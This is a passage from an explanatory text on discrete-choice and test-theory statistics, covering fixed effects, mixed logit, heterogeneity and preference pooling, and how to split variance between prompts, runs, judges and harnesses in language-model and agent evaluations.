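The most serious problem arises when *a*ᵢ is correlated with the observed factors. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives the example of price-sensitive consumers who seek out discount stores and so encounter low prices more often than others. Suppose that price has no effect on anyone, and that half of the shoppers buy something on 80% of their visits to any store while the other half buy on 20%. The reluctant shoppers make four out of five of their visits to a discount store, and the keen ones make one out of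 five of theirs there. The discount store then makes a sale on 32% of visits and the full-price store on 68%, so an analyst who ignores *a*ᵢ will wrongly conclude that high prices make people more likely to buy.

The remedy is to compare each shopper with herself. In a logit model, which is the model with logistic disturbances used for the bus, the chance of buying on visit *t* is exp(*V*ₜ + *a*) divided by 1 + exp(*V*ₜ + *a*), and the chance of not buying is 1 divided by the same amount. Take a shopper who bought on exactly one of two visits. The probability of "bought, then didn't" and the probability of "didn't, then bought" have the same denominator, so their ratio is

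exp(*V*₁ + *a*) / exp(*V*₂ + *a*) = exp(*V*₁ − *V*₂)

The persistent term cancels, whatever its value and however strongly it is correlated with price. In the store example, shoppers who visited both stores and bought at only one would split evenly between the two, which is the right answer. The method discards everyone who bought both times or never, and it doesn't estimate *a*ᵢ for any individual. It still requires the occasion-specific shocks to be independent.

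Analysts who want to know how *a*ᵢ varies across people have to keep the assumption that it is uncorrelated with *V*. In *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, McFadden and Train (2000) derive a version of this assumption from a basic postulate of preference theory, that people's tastes are set before they are given options. This justification is more convincing in an experiment, where a researcher can assign the options at random, than in a shop that customers have chosen themselves.

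### Tastes that stay and shocks that do not

The term *a*ᵢ only lets people differ in their overall inclination to say yes. In practice one commuter cares about the fare and another about the time, so their answers will diverge on some trips and agree on others. Mixed logit, the model that McFadden and Train study, gives each person a full set of weights for price, time and so on. If we call this set *β*, then a person with known *β* chooses according to an ordinary logit formula, *L*(choice | *β*). The analyst does not know anyone's *β* and averages over its distribution in the population, *g*(*β*). For a series of choices, the probability is

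*P*(choice 1, ..., choice *T*) = ∫ *L*₁(choice 1 | *β*) × ... × *L*ₜ(choice *T* | *β*) *g*(*β*) d*β*

The product is inside the integral because the same *β* applies to all of a person's choices, and only the logit shock is new each time. Averaging each choice's probability over *β* separately and then multiplying the results would treat each choice as if a different, randomly selected person had made it.

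This integral rarely has an exact solution, so analysts approximate it by simulation. They draw a value of *β* from *g*, calculate the product of logit probabilities for that value, and average the results over many draws. Train calls the approach "convenient error partitioning" because the logit part of the disturbance has an exact formula, so only the tastes need simulating.

McFadden and Train prove that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model arbitrarily closely. This flexibility makes it very useful for forecasting, but it also makes a good fit weak evidence about how people choose. The size of the logit shock is hard to interpret too. McFadden and Train note that if the tastes in the model explained every choice exactly, the estimated weights would grow without limit and the shock would become negligible relative to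 them. They consider this rare in practice because every model leaves something out, and the shock stands in for what is missing. An estimate of occasion-specific randomness therefore partly reflects what the analyst left out of the model.

Learning one person's tastes also takes a lot of data. Wilcox simulated people with fixed tastes who each made 100 choices between lotteries, then 50 more with a different range of prizes. He reports that knowing the true choice probabilities would have explained perhaps 60 or 70 percent of the differences between people in the last 50 choices, while estimates from the first 100 typically explained barely 10 percent. The proportion of safe choices in the first 100 predicted the later choices much better than a fitted model did, even when the model was correct. Poor prediction from a person's past choices therefore doesn't show that the person lacks stable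 preferences, since in these simulations it was caused only by the small number of observations.

### When lasting differences look like cause and effect

Suppose half the people in a population say yes with probability 0.9 on every occasion, and the other half with probability 0.1. The overall rate of yes answers is 0.5. No one's answer affects their next one.

Of the people who said yes once, 90% belong to the first type, because that type gives nine times as many yeses. The chance that someone in this group says yes again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Among people who said no, the chance that the next answer is yes is only 0.18. An analyst who didn't know about the types would see a gap of 64 percentage points and might conclude that saying yes once makes people more likely to say yes again.

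Economists call lasting differences between people heterogeneity, and an effect of past outcomes on later ones state dependence. Heckman's urns with different mixtures illustrate heterogeneity, and his self-reinforcing urn illustrates state dependence. The distinction matters for policy because a temporary employment programme has lasting benefits if holding a job makes it easier to get the next one. If people who have jobs would have had them even without having worked before, the benefits end with the programme.

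Two observations per person cannot distinguish these explanations. Imagine a second population in which everyone is alike, begins with an even chance of yes or no, and then repeats the previous answer with probability 0.82. The first two answers have exactly the same pattern in both populations, but later answers do not:

| | Two types, no influence | One type, repeats with probability 0.82 |
| --- | --- | --- |
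| Yes after one yes | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Yes after two yeses | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Sequence yes, yes, no | 0.045 | 0.074 |
| Sequence yes, no, yes | 0.045 | 0.016 |
| Same answer five occasions later | 0.82 | 0.55 |

With two types, a second yes is more evidence that the person is the first type, so a third yes becomes more likely. The order of the answers doesn't matter, because each person's probability is constant. In the other population, only the most recent answer matters for the next one, so a sequence that switches twice is much rarer than one that switches once, and the influence of the first answer fades.

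A slowly fading shock could produce all the numbers in the right-hand column even if one answer has no influence on the next. An experiment can separate these two cases by using a lottery to decide who has to say yes the first time. Half of those people will say yes the next time if the first answer has no influence, and 82% will if it does.

Records usually begin in the middle of a person's history, which creates a further problem for models that contain both heterogeneity and state dependence. McFadden and Train call this Heckman's initial values problem. In the two-type population, an analyst might take the first recorded answer as given but still assume that the types are evenly mixed among the people who gave it. The model would then predict that 50% of those who first said yes will say yes again. The actual figure is 82%, and the analyst would attribute the difference to an effect of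 the first answer. A treatment that McFadden and Train trace to Heckman and Burton Singer avoids this error by letting the mix of types depend on the first recorded answer, so the model can assign 90% of those who first said yes to the first type.

### Three explanations of inconsistent choices

Economists have several explanations for why one person makes different choices in the same situation. With random preferences, the person draws a complete set of tastes on each occasion and follows it exactly. With added errors, the person's tastes are fixed, but they misjudge the value of each option by a random amount. With occasional slips, the person has fixed tastes and almost always follows them, but sometimes picks an option without regard to its value.

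The explanations have different consequences in a test of rational choice. A person who maximises expected utility values a lottery by multiplying each prize's utility by its probability and summing the results. Let A be a certain payment and B a chance of a larger one. C and D offer the same prizes as A and B, but with each chance of winning cut to a quarter. This also cuts the difference in expected utility to a quarter, without changing its sign, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. Many people nevertheless choose A over B and D over C. This pattern, the common ratio effect, is part of the Allais paradox.

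Suppose a person maximises expected utility but chooses with some randomness. When tastes are fixed, A is better than B by 1 unit of utility, so C is better than D by 0.25 units. The errors added to utility follow the logit model. Random tastes favour A 73% of the time. Slips occur in 10% of choices and lead to either option equally often.

| Explanation | Chooses A over B | Chooses C over D |
| --- | --- | --- |
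| Random preferences | 73% | 73% |
| Added errors | 73% | 56% |
| Occasional slips | 95% | 95% |

Shares of 73% and 56% would be evidence against expected utility if the randomness came from changing tastes or from slips. If it came from errors added to the options' values, expected utility would predict these shares, because errors of the same size matter more when the options are closer in value. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) therefore argues that testing expected utility on random choices requires some assumption about the randomness.

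Echenique and Tserenjigmid regard independent added errors as a poor model of choice under risk, partly because such errors sometimes lead a person to choose a lottery that is worse in every respect, such as one with a smaller chance of the same prize. A person with random preferences never does this, as long as they prefer more money to less under every set of tastes they might draw. A person who slips does sometimes choose the worse lottery, but is as likely to do so when the mistake is large as when it is trivial. Choices between an option and an obviously inferior version of it are therefore one of the better ways to distinguish the explanations.

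Their own solution is to look only at majorities. If someone chooses A over B more than half the time, they should also choose C over D more than half the time. In the table above, all three people pass. Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied this test to 143 studies from an earlier survey. The survey had found evidence consistent with the common ratio effect in 78% of them. The stricter test reduced this to 41%, with the reverse effect in 7%. When they applied the test to newer experiments by McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, which used a wider range of lotteries, the effect and its reverse appeared equally often, at 10% each. How common the effect seems to be therefore depends on the choice of lotteries as well as on the model of randomness.

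The majority test works for a single person with added errors, but it can fail when the data combine different people. Suppose that 60% of a group prefer A to B by 4 units and 40% prefer B to A by 20 units, all with logit errors. Nearly everyone in the larger camp chooses A, so A's share is 59%. Cutting the chances of winning to a quarter turns A into C and B into D. The larger camp's preference shrinks to 1 unit, and only 73% of its members choose C, while almost everyone in the smaller camp still has a strong enough preference to choose D. C's share is then 44%, so the majority choice switches from A to D even though everyone in the group maximises expected utility.

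### Consistent people, inconsistent totals

Si studies this effect of pooling in detail. She begins with the ordinary assumption that each option has a position on a single scale of value, and that how often people choose one option over another depends only on the positions of those two options. If people usually choose A over B and B over C, then A and C must be even further apart on the scale, so people should choose A over C at least as often as they choose A over B or B over C.

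Data on snacks appear to contradict this. In an experiment by John Clithero, 84% of participants chose KitKat over M&M's and 58% chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks, so at least 84% should have chosen KitKat over Fruit Snacks. Only 61% did. One explanation is that a chocolate bar and a fruit snack are hard to compare, which makes the choice between them more random. But Si shows that a group of people who never waver could produce the same figures:

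| Ranking, best to worst | Share of people |
| --- | --- |
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |

KitKat ranks above M&M's for 58 + 23 + 3 = 84% of these people, and above Fruit Snacks for 58 + 3 = 61%. The second figure is lower because many people like Fruit Snacks best, but most of them still prefer KitKat to M&M's.

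Pooling choices can even produce circular preferences. In the same experiment, 58% chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks, 58% chose Fruit Snacks over Reese's, and 58% chose Reese's over M&M's. No single ranking fits these majorities, but a mixture of three groups with different rankings does.

Differences between people can explain only some patterns of choice. Suppose 90% choose A over B, 90% choose B over C, and 60% choose A over C. Anyone who consistently ranks C above A must also rank B above A or C above B, and at most 10% of people do each of these. So at most 20% could choose C over A, yet 40% do. Some comparisons in such a population must be noisier than the scale of value allows. Si can use this limit to test whether differences between people are a sufficient explanation.

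In the snack data, differences between people were enough to explain every violation of the single-scale assumption. The 31 participants each chose once between every pair of 17 snacks. When Si treated the group as one person, 42% of the 680 possible sets of three snacks violated the assumption, but none did once she allowed for different types of people. In a second dataset, where people judged which of two distorted images was closer to an original, allowing for types reduced the share of violations from 30% to 0.1%.

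More flexible models can fit a wider range of data, so Si also calculated how often each model would accept purely random data. For sets of five options, her mixture of types would accept 4.8% of random data, compared with 11.7% for the most permissive of the models in which everyone is alike but some pairs are harder to compare. The mixture still fitted both datasets better, and its lower acceptance rate makes that stronger evidence in its favour.

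Si proves that with six or fewer options, pairwise choice shares cannot distinguish a mixture of people whose choices never change from a mixture of people whose own choices are random but follow the single-scale rule, so her result does not show that each person was consistent. The evidence on individuals comes from a separate part of Clithero's experiment, in which participants said ten times whether they preferred each snack to the same chocolate bar. Of the 31 participants, 26 were consistent across all ten answers for both Fruit Snacks and M&M's. Of those 26, nine preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, and six had the opposite preferences.

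If each participant had chosen the preferred snack with probability 0.9, independently every time, only about 12% of them (0.9²⁰), or four people, would have been consistent on both questions. Most participants therefore either had probabilities very close to 0 or 1 or remembered and repeated their earlier answers. Either would make a person's disturbance persist throughout the experiment, but only a stable preference would be likely to last until the following month.

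### What happens to the disturbance when the options change

So far, the person has faced the same options each time. A forecast often involves a new set of options, and the analyst must then decide whether the person's disturbances stay the same or take new values.

Suppose a café offers tea and coffee, *V* is the same for both, and the disturbances are independent with the same distribution. Half of the customers choose each drink. If the café adds juice with the same *V*, each drink will get a third of the customers. This is true whether the disturbances carry over or not, but what happens to the customers who would have chosen tea is different:

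| Choice of former tea drinkers | Disturbances carry over | New disturbances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tea | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Coffee | 0 | 1/3 |
| Juice | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If the disturbances carry over, no tea drinker will switch to coffee, because tea still has the higher total. They will switch to juice only if its total is higher than tea's. If the disturbances are new, their earlier choice is irrelevant. The café's sales figures, both before and after juice is added, would be the same in either case, so we can't tell from choice frequencies alone whether the disturbances carry over. But the number of people affected differs: adding juice changes what a third of the customers drink if the disturbances carry over, and what two thirds drink if they don't.

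Random utility theory allows disturbances to carry over from one set of options to another. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) describes a random utility model as drawing a "choice type", meaning a complete plan of what to choose from each set of options, and then carrying out that plan without further randomness. This is reasonable if the disturbance is a lasting taste that the analyst failed to record, but not if it is a slip, because there is no reason for a lapse of attention in front of two drinks to recur in front of three. Observing the same people with both sets of options helps, but they make the second choice later, when the occasion-specific part of the disturbance has changed. By contrast, a language model's sampler can reuse its random numbers with a different prompt.

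Some choice frequencies do rule out the standard model. Hess and colleagues explain that under utility maximisation, adding an option cannot make people more likely to choose an existing one, a property called regularity. If tea sold better after the café added juice, the value of tea relative to coffee must have depended on what else was on the menu. But regularity also holds when the disturbances are drawn anew each time from the same distribution, as in the right-hand column, where the share of tea drinkers in the whole café falls from a half to a third. A fall in tea sales is therefore consistent with regularity, but it doesn't show whether the remaining tea drinkers are the same people as before.

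## Measuring how much variation lies between prompts and how much between runs

Psychologists had a similar problem with test scores. A pupil who takes the same kind of test twice rarely gets the same mark, so part of the gap between two pupils' marks would disappear on another day. Methods from test theory estimate how large that part is, and they also work for language models, with prompts in place of pupils and samples in place of test days.

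### True scores and imagined repetitions

*Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores*, a 1968 textbook by Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, gives the standard definition of a person's true score on a test, which is the average score the person would get over an endless series of independent repetitions. The error on one occasion is the observed score minus that average, so errors average zero by definition. This approach requires few assumptions about the data. In *The Axioms and Principal Results of Classical Test Theory*, Novick (1965) had already derived the theory's axioms from a sampling rule and the assumption that a person's score is a random variable with a finite, positive variance.

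Nobody can carry out such repetitions on a person, because the person will remember the questions, learn from them and get tired. Lord and Novick therefore borrowed a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks Mr. Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, erases his memory of being asked, and repeats this many times. Mr. Brown isn't sure what he thinks, so his answers vary, and his true score is the proportion that are favourable.

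A language model can answer each time in a fresh context, so the repetitions imagined in the thought experiment can actually be run. The true score for a given prompt is the model's response probability. Lord and Novick called the distribution of a person's scores over the imagined repetitions a propensity distribution, but their term applies to a single test, while a model's propensity covers a stated set of prompts.

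A true score includes every error that recurs, so the word "true" can mislead. If a grader always mistakes cautious answers for refusals, every prompt that tends to produce cautious answers will have a higher true refusal score, and repeating the prompts won't remove the error. A true score is also specific to one test, so a reworded request, which counts as a different test, has its own true score.

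A probability in test theory can describe one person, as it does for Mr. Brown, or a population. Item response theory models the probability of a correct answer using the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Holland (1990), in *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models*, contrasts two interpretations of that probability. One assumes a "stochastic subject", whose own answers are random. The other attributes the randomness to the selection of people, as McFadden did for commuters.

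A language model with an ordinary sampler is a stochastic subject, meaning that its answer to the same prompt can vary between runs. An evaluation usually covers many prompts selected from a much larger number of possible ones, so its results also contain randomness from the choice of prompts.

### Splitting the variance

Let *Y* be 1 if a sample shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p*ᵢ be the response probability of prompt *i*. If the evaluator picks a prompt at random and samples it once, the law of total variance says that

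Var(*Y*) = Var(*p*ᵢ) + mean of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

Var(*p*ᵢ) is the between-prompt variance. The other term is the within-prompt variance, because a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*).

To check the formula, let *m* be the average of the response probabilities and *s* the average of their squares. The between-prompt variance is *s* − *m*², and the within-prompt variance is *m* − *s*. They add up to *m* − *m*², or *m*(1 − *m*), so the overall rate determines the total variance but not how it divides. The intraclass correlation measures that division, since it is the between-prompt variance divided by the total.

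The three models that refused 20 of 100 prompts on average all have a total variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16:

| Model | Between prompts | Within prompts | Intraclass correlation | Two samples agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always refuses 20 prompts, never the others (case A) | 0.16 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Refuses every prompt with probability 0.2 (case B) | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 68% |
| Refuses half with probability 0.1, half with 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 70% |

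The last column, the average rate of agreement, is 1 minus twice the within-prompt variance, because two samples of a prompt disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The intraclass correlation is the correlation between two samples of the same prompt when the evaluator picks the prompt at random.

### An estimate from forty samples

In practice the evaluator doesn't know the response probabilities and has to estimate both variances from samples. Suppose a model is sampled ten times on each of four prompts and shows the behaviour in 10, 8, 2 and 0 of the samples, so the observed rates are 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

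The evaluator estimates the within-prompt variance by calculating *r*(1 − *r*) for each observed rate *r* and multiplying it by 10/9. The multiplication is needed because samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true probability. The results are 0, 0.178, 0.178 and 0, which average 0.089.

To estimate the between-prompt variance, the evaluator starts with the spread of the observed rates. Their average is 0.5, and the squared distances from it are 0.25, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.25. Dividing their sum, 0.68, by 3 (one less than the number of prompts) gives 0.227. This figure is too high because chance differences between the observed rates and the response probabilities add to the spread. An average of ten samples has a tenth of the variance of one sample, so the evaluator subtracts 0.089/10, or 0.009. The corrected between-prompt variance is 0.218, and the intraclass correlation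 is 0.218/(0.218 + 0.089), or 0.71.

The correction is small in this example but matters a great deal with fewer samples. Suppose the evaluator draws two samples per prompt in case B, where all prompts have the same response probability. Chance alone will give the observed rates a variance of about 0.16/2 = 0.08. Without the correction, the estimated intraclass correlation would be around 0.08/(0.08 + 0.16), or a third, when the correct value is 0. With ten samples per prompt, the uncorrected estimate would still be around 0.09. The corrected estimate is right on average, but in a case like this it will often be slightly below zero, which analysts usually report as zero.

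With one sample per prompt, the evaluator can't complete the first step of the calculation, because measuring variation between runs takes at least two outcomes from the same prompt. The evaluator can still estimate the sum of the two variances, but that sum depends only on the overall rate.

Four prompts are too few for a reliable answer. The two estimates in the example add up to 0.307, but a yes-or-no outcome can't have a variance above 0.25. The excess arises because the calculation treats the four prompts as a random selection from a larger set, and four prompts give only a rough estimate of that set's spread. Adding more prompts would improve the estimate, but even a thousand samples of each of these four would not help much.

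### A fixed benchmark or all similar questions

Whether to treat the prompts as a selection from a larger set depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in a particular test. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the similar questions that the test could have included.

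The distinction has a large effect on the uncertainty. If the four prompts in the example are the only ones that matter, the average of 0.5 has a typical error of about 0.05, all of it from sampling the answers. If the average is meant to estimate the result for the larger set of prompts, its typical error is about 0.24, because a different four prompts might have produced a very different result. Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages), and found that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

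To estimate generalized accuracy, they recommend generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but which AI evaluators rarely use. In the simplest version, the probability *p* that a model answers a question correctly follows

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

where *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. The analyst estimates a separate ability for every model but treats the difficulties as draws from a bell curve, and estimates the width of that curve from the data. The difficulty plays the same part as the persistent term in the economists' panel model. Because all the questions share one curve, the answers to each question help to estimate the spread of the others.

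These statistical models gave about the same accuracy figures as simple averages, with less uncertainty. The gain depends on additional assumptions, such as the shape of the bell curve, which the analyst can partly check. The estimated difficulties also help in examining a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 language models.

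NIST's summary of this work, *New Report*, compares two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which a group of models averaged about 83%. "Penguins in a Table" has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models were more consistent on individual table questions than on individual arguments, but their performance varied more between table questions than between arguments.

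This is partly arithmetic. With an average of 83%, the total variance is about 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.14 for either task, so a task with less variance within questions must have more between them. An evaluator who wants to find which questions a model gets wrong still needs fewer samples for the table problems, because a wrong answer there is a better sign that the model will get the same question wrong again. The format may contribute to the inconsistency in Formal Fallacies. Each argument is either valid or invalid, so a model that guesses will be right about half the time, which gives the largest possible within-question variance.

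### Agents that attempt the same task 64 times

Agents have more opportunities to vary than models that answer a question directly, because their runs also depend on search results, tool errors and time limits. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) estimated intraclass correlations for agents on two benchmarks. They used the 165 validation questions from GAIA, which tests reasoning, calculation and tool use at three levels of difficulty, and a random 50 of the 824 questions in FRAMES, which requires combining information from several documents. They ran most agents 64 times on every question, had another model judge the answers, and counted any run longer than two minutes as wrong.

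The table below shows the results for two OpenAI models with web search on GAIA's validation set. The within-question variance in the last column follows from the intraclass correlation and the between-question variance.

| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | Intraclass correlation | Between questions | Within questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.100 | 0.08 |
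| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.185 | 0.05 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.119 | 0.06 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.187 | 0.06 |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.019 | 0.04 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.160 | 0.09 |

On FRAMES, the eight agents had intraclass correlations between 0.496 and 0.735. In most of these tests, more than half the variance was therefore between questions, but a substantial part was between runs of the same agent on the same question.

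Mustahsan and colleagues also recalculated the GAIA figures using fewer runs and found that the estimates fell steadily as the number of runs increased. For GPT-5 on level 3, the intraclass correlation was 0.686 with two runs per question, 0.658 with four and 0.629 with all 64. They attribute this to regression to the mean and conclude that evaluators need 8 to 16 runs per question for the easier levels and about 32 for the hardest.

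A simpler explanation is that their formula for the between-question variance doesn't correct for chance differences in the observed rates. Given their variances from 64 runs, the uncorrected formula should give 0.685 with two runs and 0.659 with four, almost exactly the values they reported. The other levels show a similar pattern. With the correction, the estimates would not fall systematically as runs are added, although those from two runs would still be imprecise. The advice about the number of runs therefore reflects the formula more than the agents. The correction would change the figures from 64 runs by less than 0.01.

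### Why a higher intraclass correlation may not mean a more consistent model

Mustahsan and colleagues treat the intraclass correlation as a measure of an agent's consistency. On level 3 of GAIA, GPT-5's value is twice GPT-4o's, and they call this a dramatic improvement in consistency.

The last column of the table shows the opposite, with GPT-5's within-question variance on level 3 about twice GPT-4o's. Two runs of GPT-4o on the same question would have the same outcome about 91% of the time, compared with about 81% for GPT-5. GPT-4o was consistent because it nearly always failed. Its intraclass correlation is low because its success rate barely differs between questions, so even a small amount of randomness makes up a large share of the total variance. On FRAMES, GPT-5 had the lowest intraclass correlation of the eight agents, but Qwen3-235B had a higher within-question variance (0.10 compared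 with 0.09) and was therefore less consistent from run to run.

An intraclass correlation describes a model together with a set of prompts, so changing the prompts can change it even when the model stays the same. In the example with four prompts, the estimate was 0.71. If the evaluator had used only the two prompts with 8 and 2 occurrences, the within-prompt variance would have been 0.178, the corrected between-prompt variance 0.162, and the intraclass correlation 0.48. Adding prompts that always or never produce the behaviour raises the correlation, so a benchmark designer could make any model look more reliable by including some very easy questions and some impossible ones.

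The intraclass correlation does rank models correctly by consistency if they have the same average rate on the same prompts. Their total variance is then equal, so a higher correlation means less variance within prompts. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example of two agents that both have 73% accuracy but intraclass correlations of 0.66 and 0.30. Two runs on the same question would agree about 87% of the time for the first agent and 72% for the second.

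Comparing intraclass correlations can be badly misleading when models differ in accuracy. For example, if a model always passes 90 of 100 tests and always fails the other 10, its intraclass correlation is 1. If its successor passes each test with probability 0.99, the intraclass correlation falls to 0, although the successor is better and two of its runs still agree 98% of the time. For a model that passes every test every time, the intraclass correlation is undefined because the results have no variance. Mustahsan and colleagues advise developers who are replacing part of a larger system to trust a gain in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation also rises. Developers who followed that advice would reject this successor. Their other recommendation, to report the within-question variance next to the accuracy, is sounder because that variance directly determines how often two runs agree.

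### Wording and judges

So far, we have treated all variation between samples of the same prompt as one kind of randomness and held everything else fixed. In a real evaluation, someone also chooses the wording of the instructions, the grader and the scoring rule, and different choices might change the result.

*The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues, 1972) sets out generalizability theory for psychological tests. The theory deals with several sources of error at once. The analyst collects data in which these sources vary, for example by having several examiners mark every essay, and estimates how much variance each source contributes. The analyst can then calculate how precise the average score would be with more or fewer essays, examiners or occasions.

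Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies this method to language models. In simplified form, an average over *N* test items, *V* wordings of the instructions, *M* judges and *K* repetitions of each combination has the variance

*A*/*N* + *B*/*V* + *C*/*M* + *D*/(*NVMK*)

Here *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* are the variances due to items, wordings, judges and repetitions. The full formula also has terms for combinations, such as a judge who is unusually strict about certain items. Repeating everything more often increases *K*, which reduces only the last term. If judges differ in strictness by 5 percentage points, an evaluator who uses one judge will have an error of about that size, no matter how many repetitions they run.

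Messing tested this on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, where he works. Three language models judged 141 responses to 36 prompts, using several wordings of the instructions. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and differences in how each judge reacted to particular items or wordings accounted for another 29%. Randomness between repeated judgments was a large source of variation in a single label, but it contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score because it averages out over so many judgments.

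The responses in this experiment were fixed texts and only the judgments were repeated, so the figure of 0.5% doesn't measure randomness in a model's own answers. A model that received the 36 prompts again might have responded differently. The experiment shows that repeating a judgment with the same judge misses most of the uncertainty about a safety score. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only three judges, but the terms that involve judges still made up 68% to 83% of the variance when Messing left out any one judge.

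More data can make the problem worse. Messing ran a simulation with matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, but had models judge the answers instead. He used one judge and one wording to calculate the usual 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the correct value 95% of the time. With 2,000 matches, the interval contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time. A larger sample narrows the interval around one judge's verdict, which may differ from the average verdict.

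Judges add no variation on a multiple-choice test with an answer key, and wording may add little. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average. But Messing had excluded a fifth wording that didn't ask the models to answer with a letter. Many responses to it were cut off before they reached an answer. If he had included this wording and counted the cut-off responses as wrong, the share due to wording would have risen to 70%. Most of that increase would have come from how incomplete answers were scored, so an estimate of a model's sensitivity to wording depends on which wordings and scoring rules the evaluator accepts.

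### The configuration of an agent

For agents, the instructions are part of a harness, the software that supplies the tools and runs the model step by step. Messing reanalysed 22,198 runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. The leaderboard's published intervals account only for variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for differences between tasks and between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

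The wider intervals are appropriate for someone who wants to know which model is better in general, because a model's lead may depend on the harness used in the test. A company that will use a model with one particular harness has no reason to include the variation between harnesses.

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied an agent's configuration on a much larger scale. Their agent had to find and operate specialised scientific models, for example to predict the structure of RNA molecules. They changed how much information the agent received about the right model, how it used reasoning, how firmly they told it in the prompt to check its work, how much time it had, and which of three Qwen models it ran on. They ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times on four tasks.

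Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores on three of the tasks was between runs of the same configuration. Chance also partly determined whether runs finished on time, since 72% of the configurations on the RNA task finished in some of their five runs but not in others. The 54% is probably too low if it comes from simply dividing up the observed variance, because each configuration's five-run average still contains chance differences. Correcting for these would raise the between-run share to about two thirds.

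The information given to the agent had the largest effect of the five factors. Average scores at the least and most helpful levels differed by 1.5 to 1.9 times the standard deviation between runs of the same configuration. Instructions to check the work changed average scores by at most 0.13 times that standard deviation. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit had the largest effect instead.

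Like an intraclass correlation, the 54% figure depends on what the researchers chose to vary. If they had changed only the instructions to check the work, nearly all the variance would have been between runs, and if they had changed only the information, the share between runs would have been smaller.

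## Whether varying choices come from one stable preference or several

Variance measures how much a model's answers differ, but not whether they are consistent with one another. Suppose a model compares three jokes in pairs and picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each in 70% of samples. These probabilities may be stable, yet no ranking of the jokes agrees with all three majorities. A researcher could interpret the pattern as noise around one ranking, a blend of several rankings, or a sign that no ranking holds across prompts.

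### One score for each item

The usual approach is a random utility model, which gives each item a single score, θ, for all comparisons. Item *i* beats item *j* when θᵢ + εᵢ > θⱼ + εⱼ, where each ε is a random disturbance.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed normally distributed disturbances in 1927. If they are independent and all have standard deviation *s*, then

*P*(*i* over *j*) = Φ((θᵢ − θⱼ) / (*s*√2))

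where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The Bradley-Terry model uses Gumbel disturbances instead, which gives the softmax formula for two options:

*P*(*i* over *j*) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

The two curves are similar. If *i* scores 1 point higher, it wins 76% of the time in Thurstone's model with *s* = 1, and 73% in the Bradley-Terry model. An analyst looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

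*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) describes this as the standard way to treat language models' choices. One of its examples is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which fitted a Thurstonian model to language models' choices between pairs of options.

The fitting procedure produces scores even when no ranking fits the data. The best fit for the three jokes gives them all the same score, which predicts that the model will choose each joke in a pair 50% of the time. An analyst who looked only at the scores would conclude that the model was indifferent, although it has a clear favourite in every pair.

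Researchers can test for a single ranking using strong stochastic transitivity, the single-scale rule from Si's study of snacks. If *i* usually beats *j* and *j* usually beats *k*, then *i* must beat *k* at least as often as *i* beats *j* or *j* beats *k*, whichever is more frequent. A weaker condition requires only that *i* beat *k* more than half the time.

Suppose A beats B in every sample, B beats C in 60%, and A beats C in 60%. The majorities agree with the ranking A, B, C, so these choices satisfy the weak condition, but they violate the strong one because A would have to beat C in every sample if all three were on a single scale.

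### Reading preferences from logits

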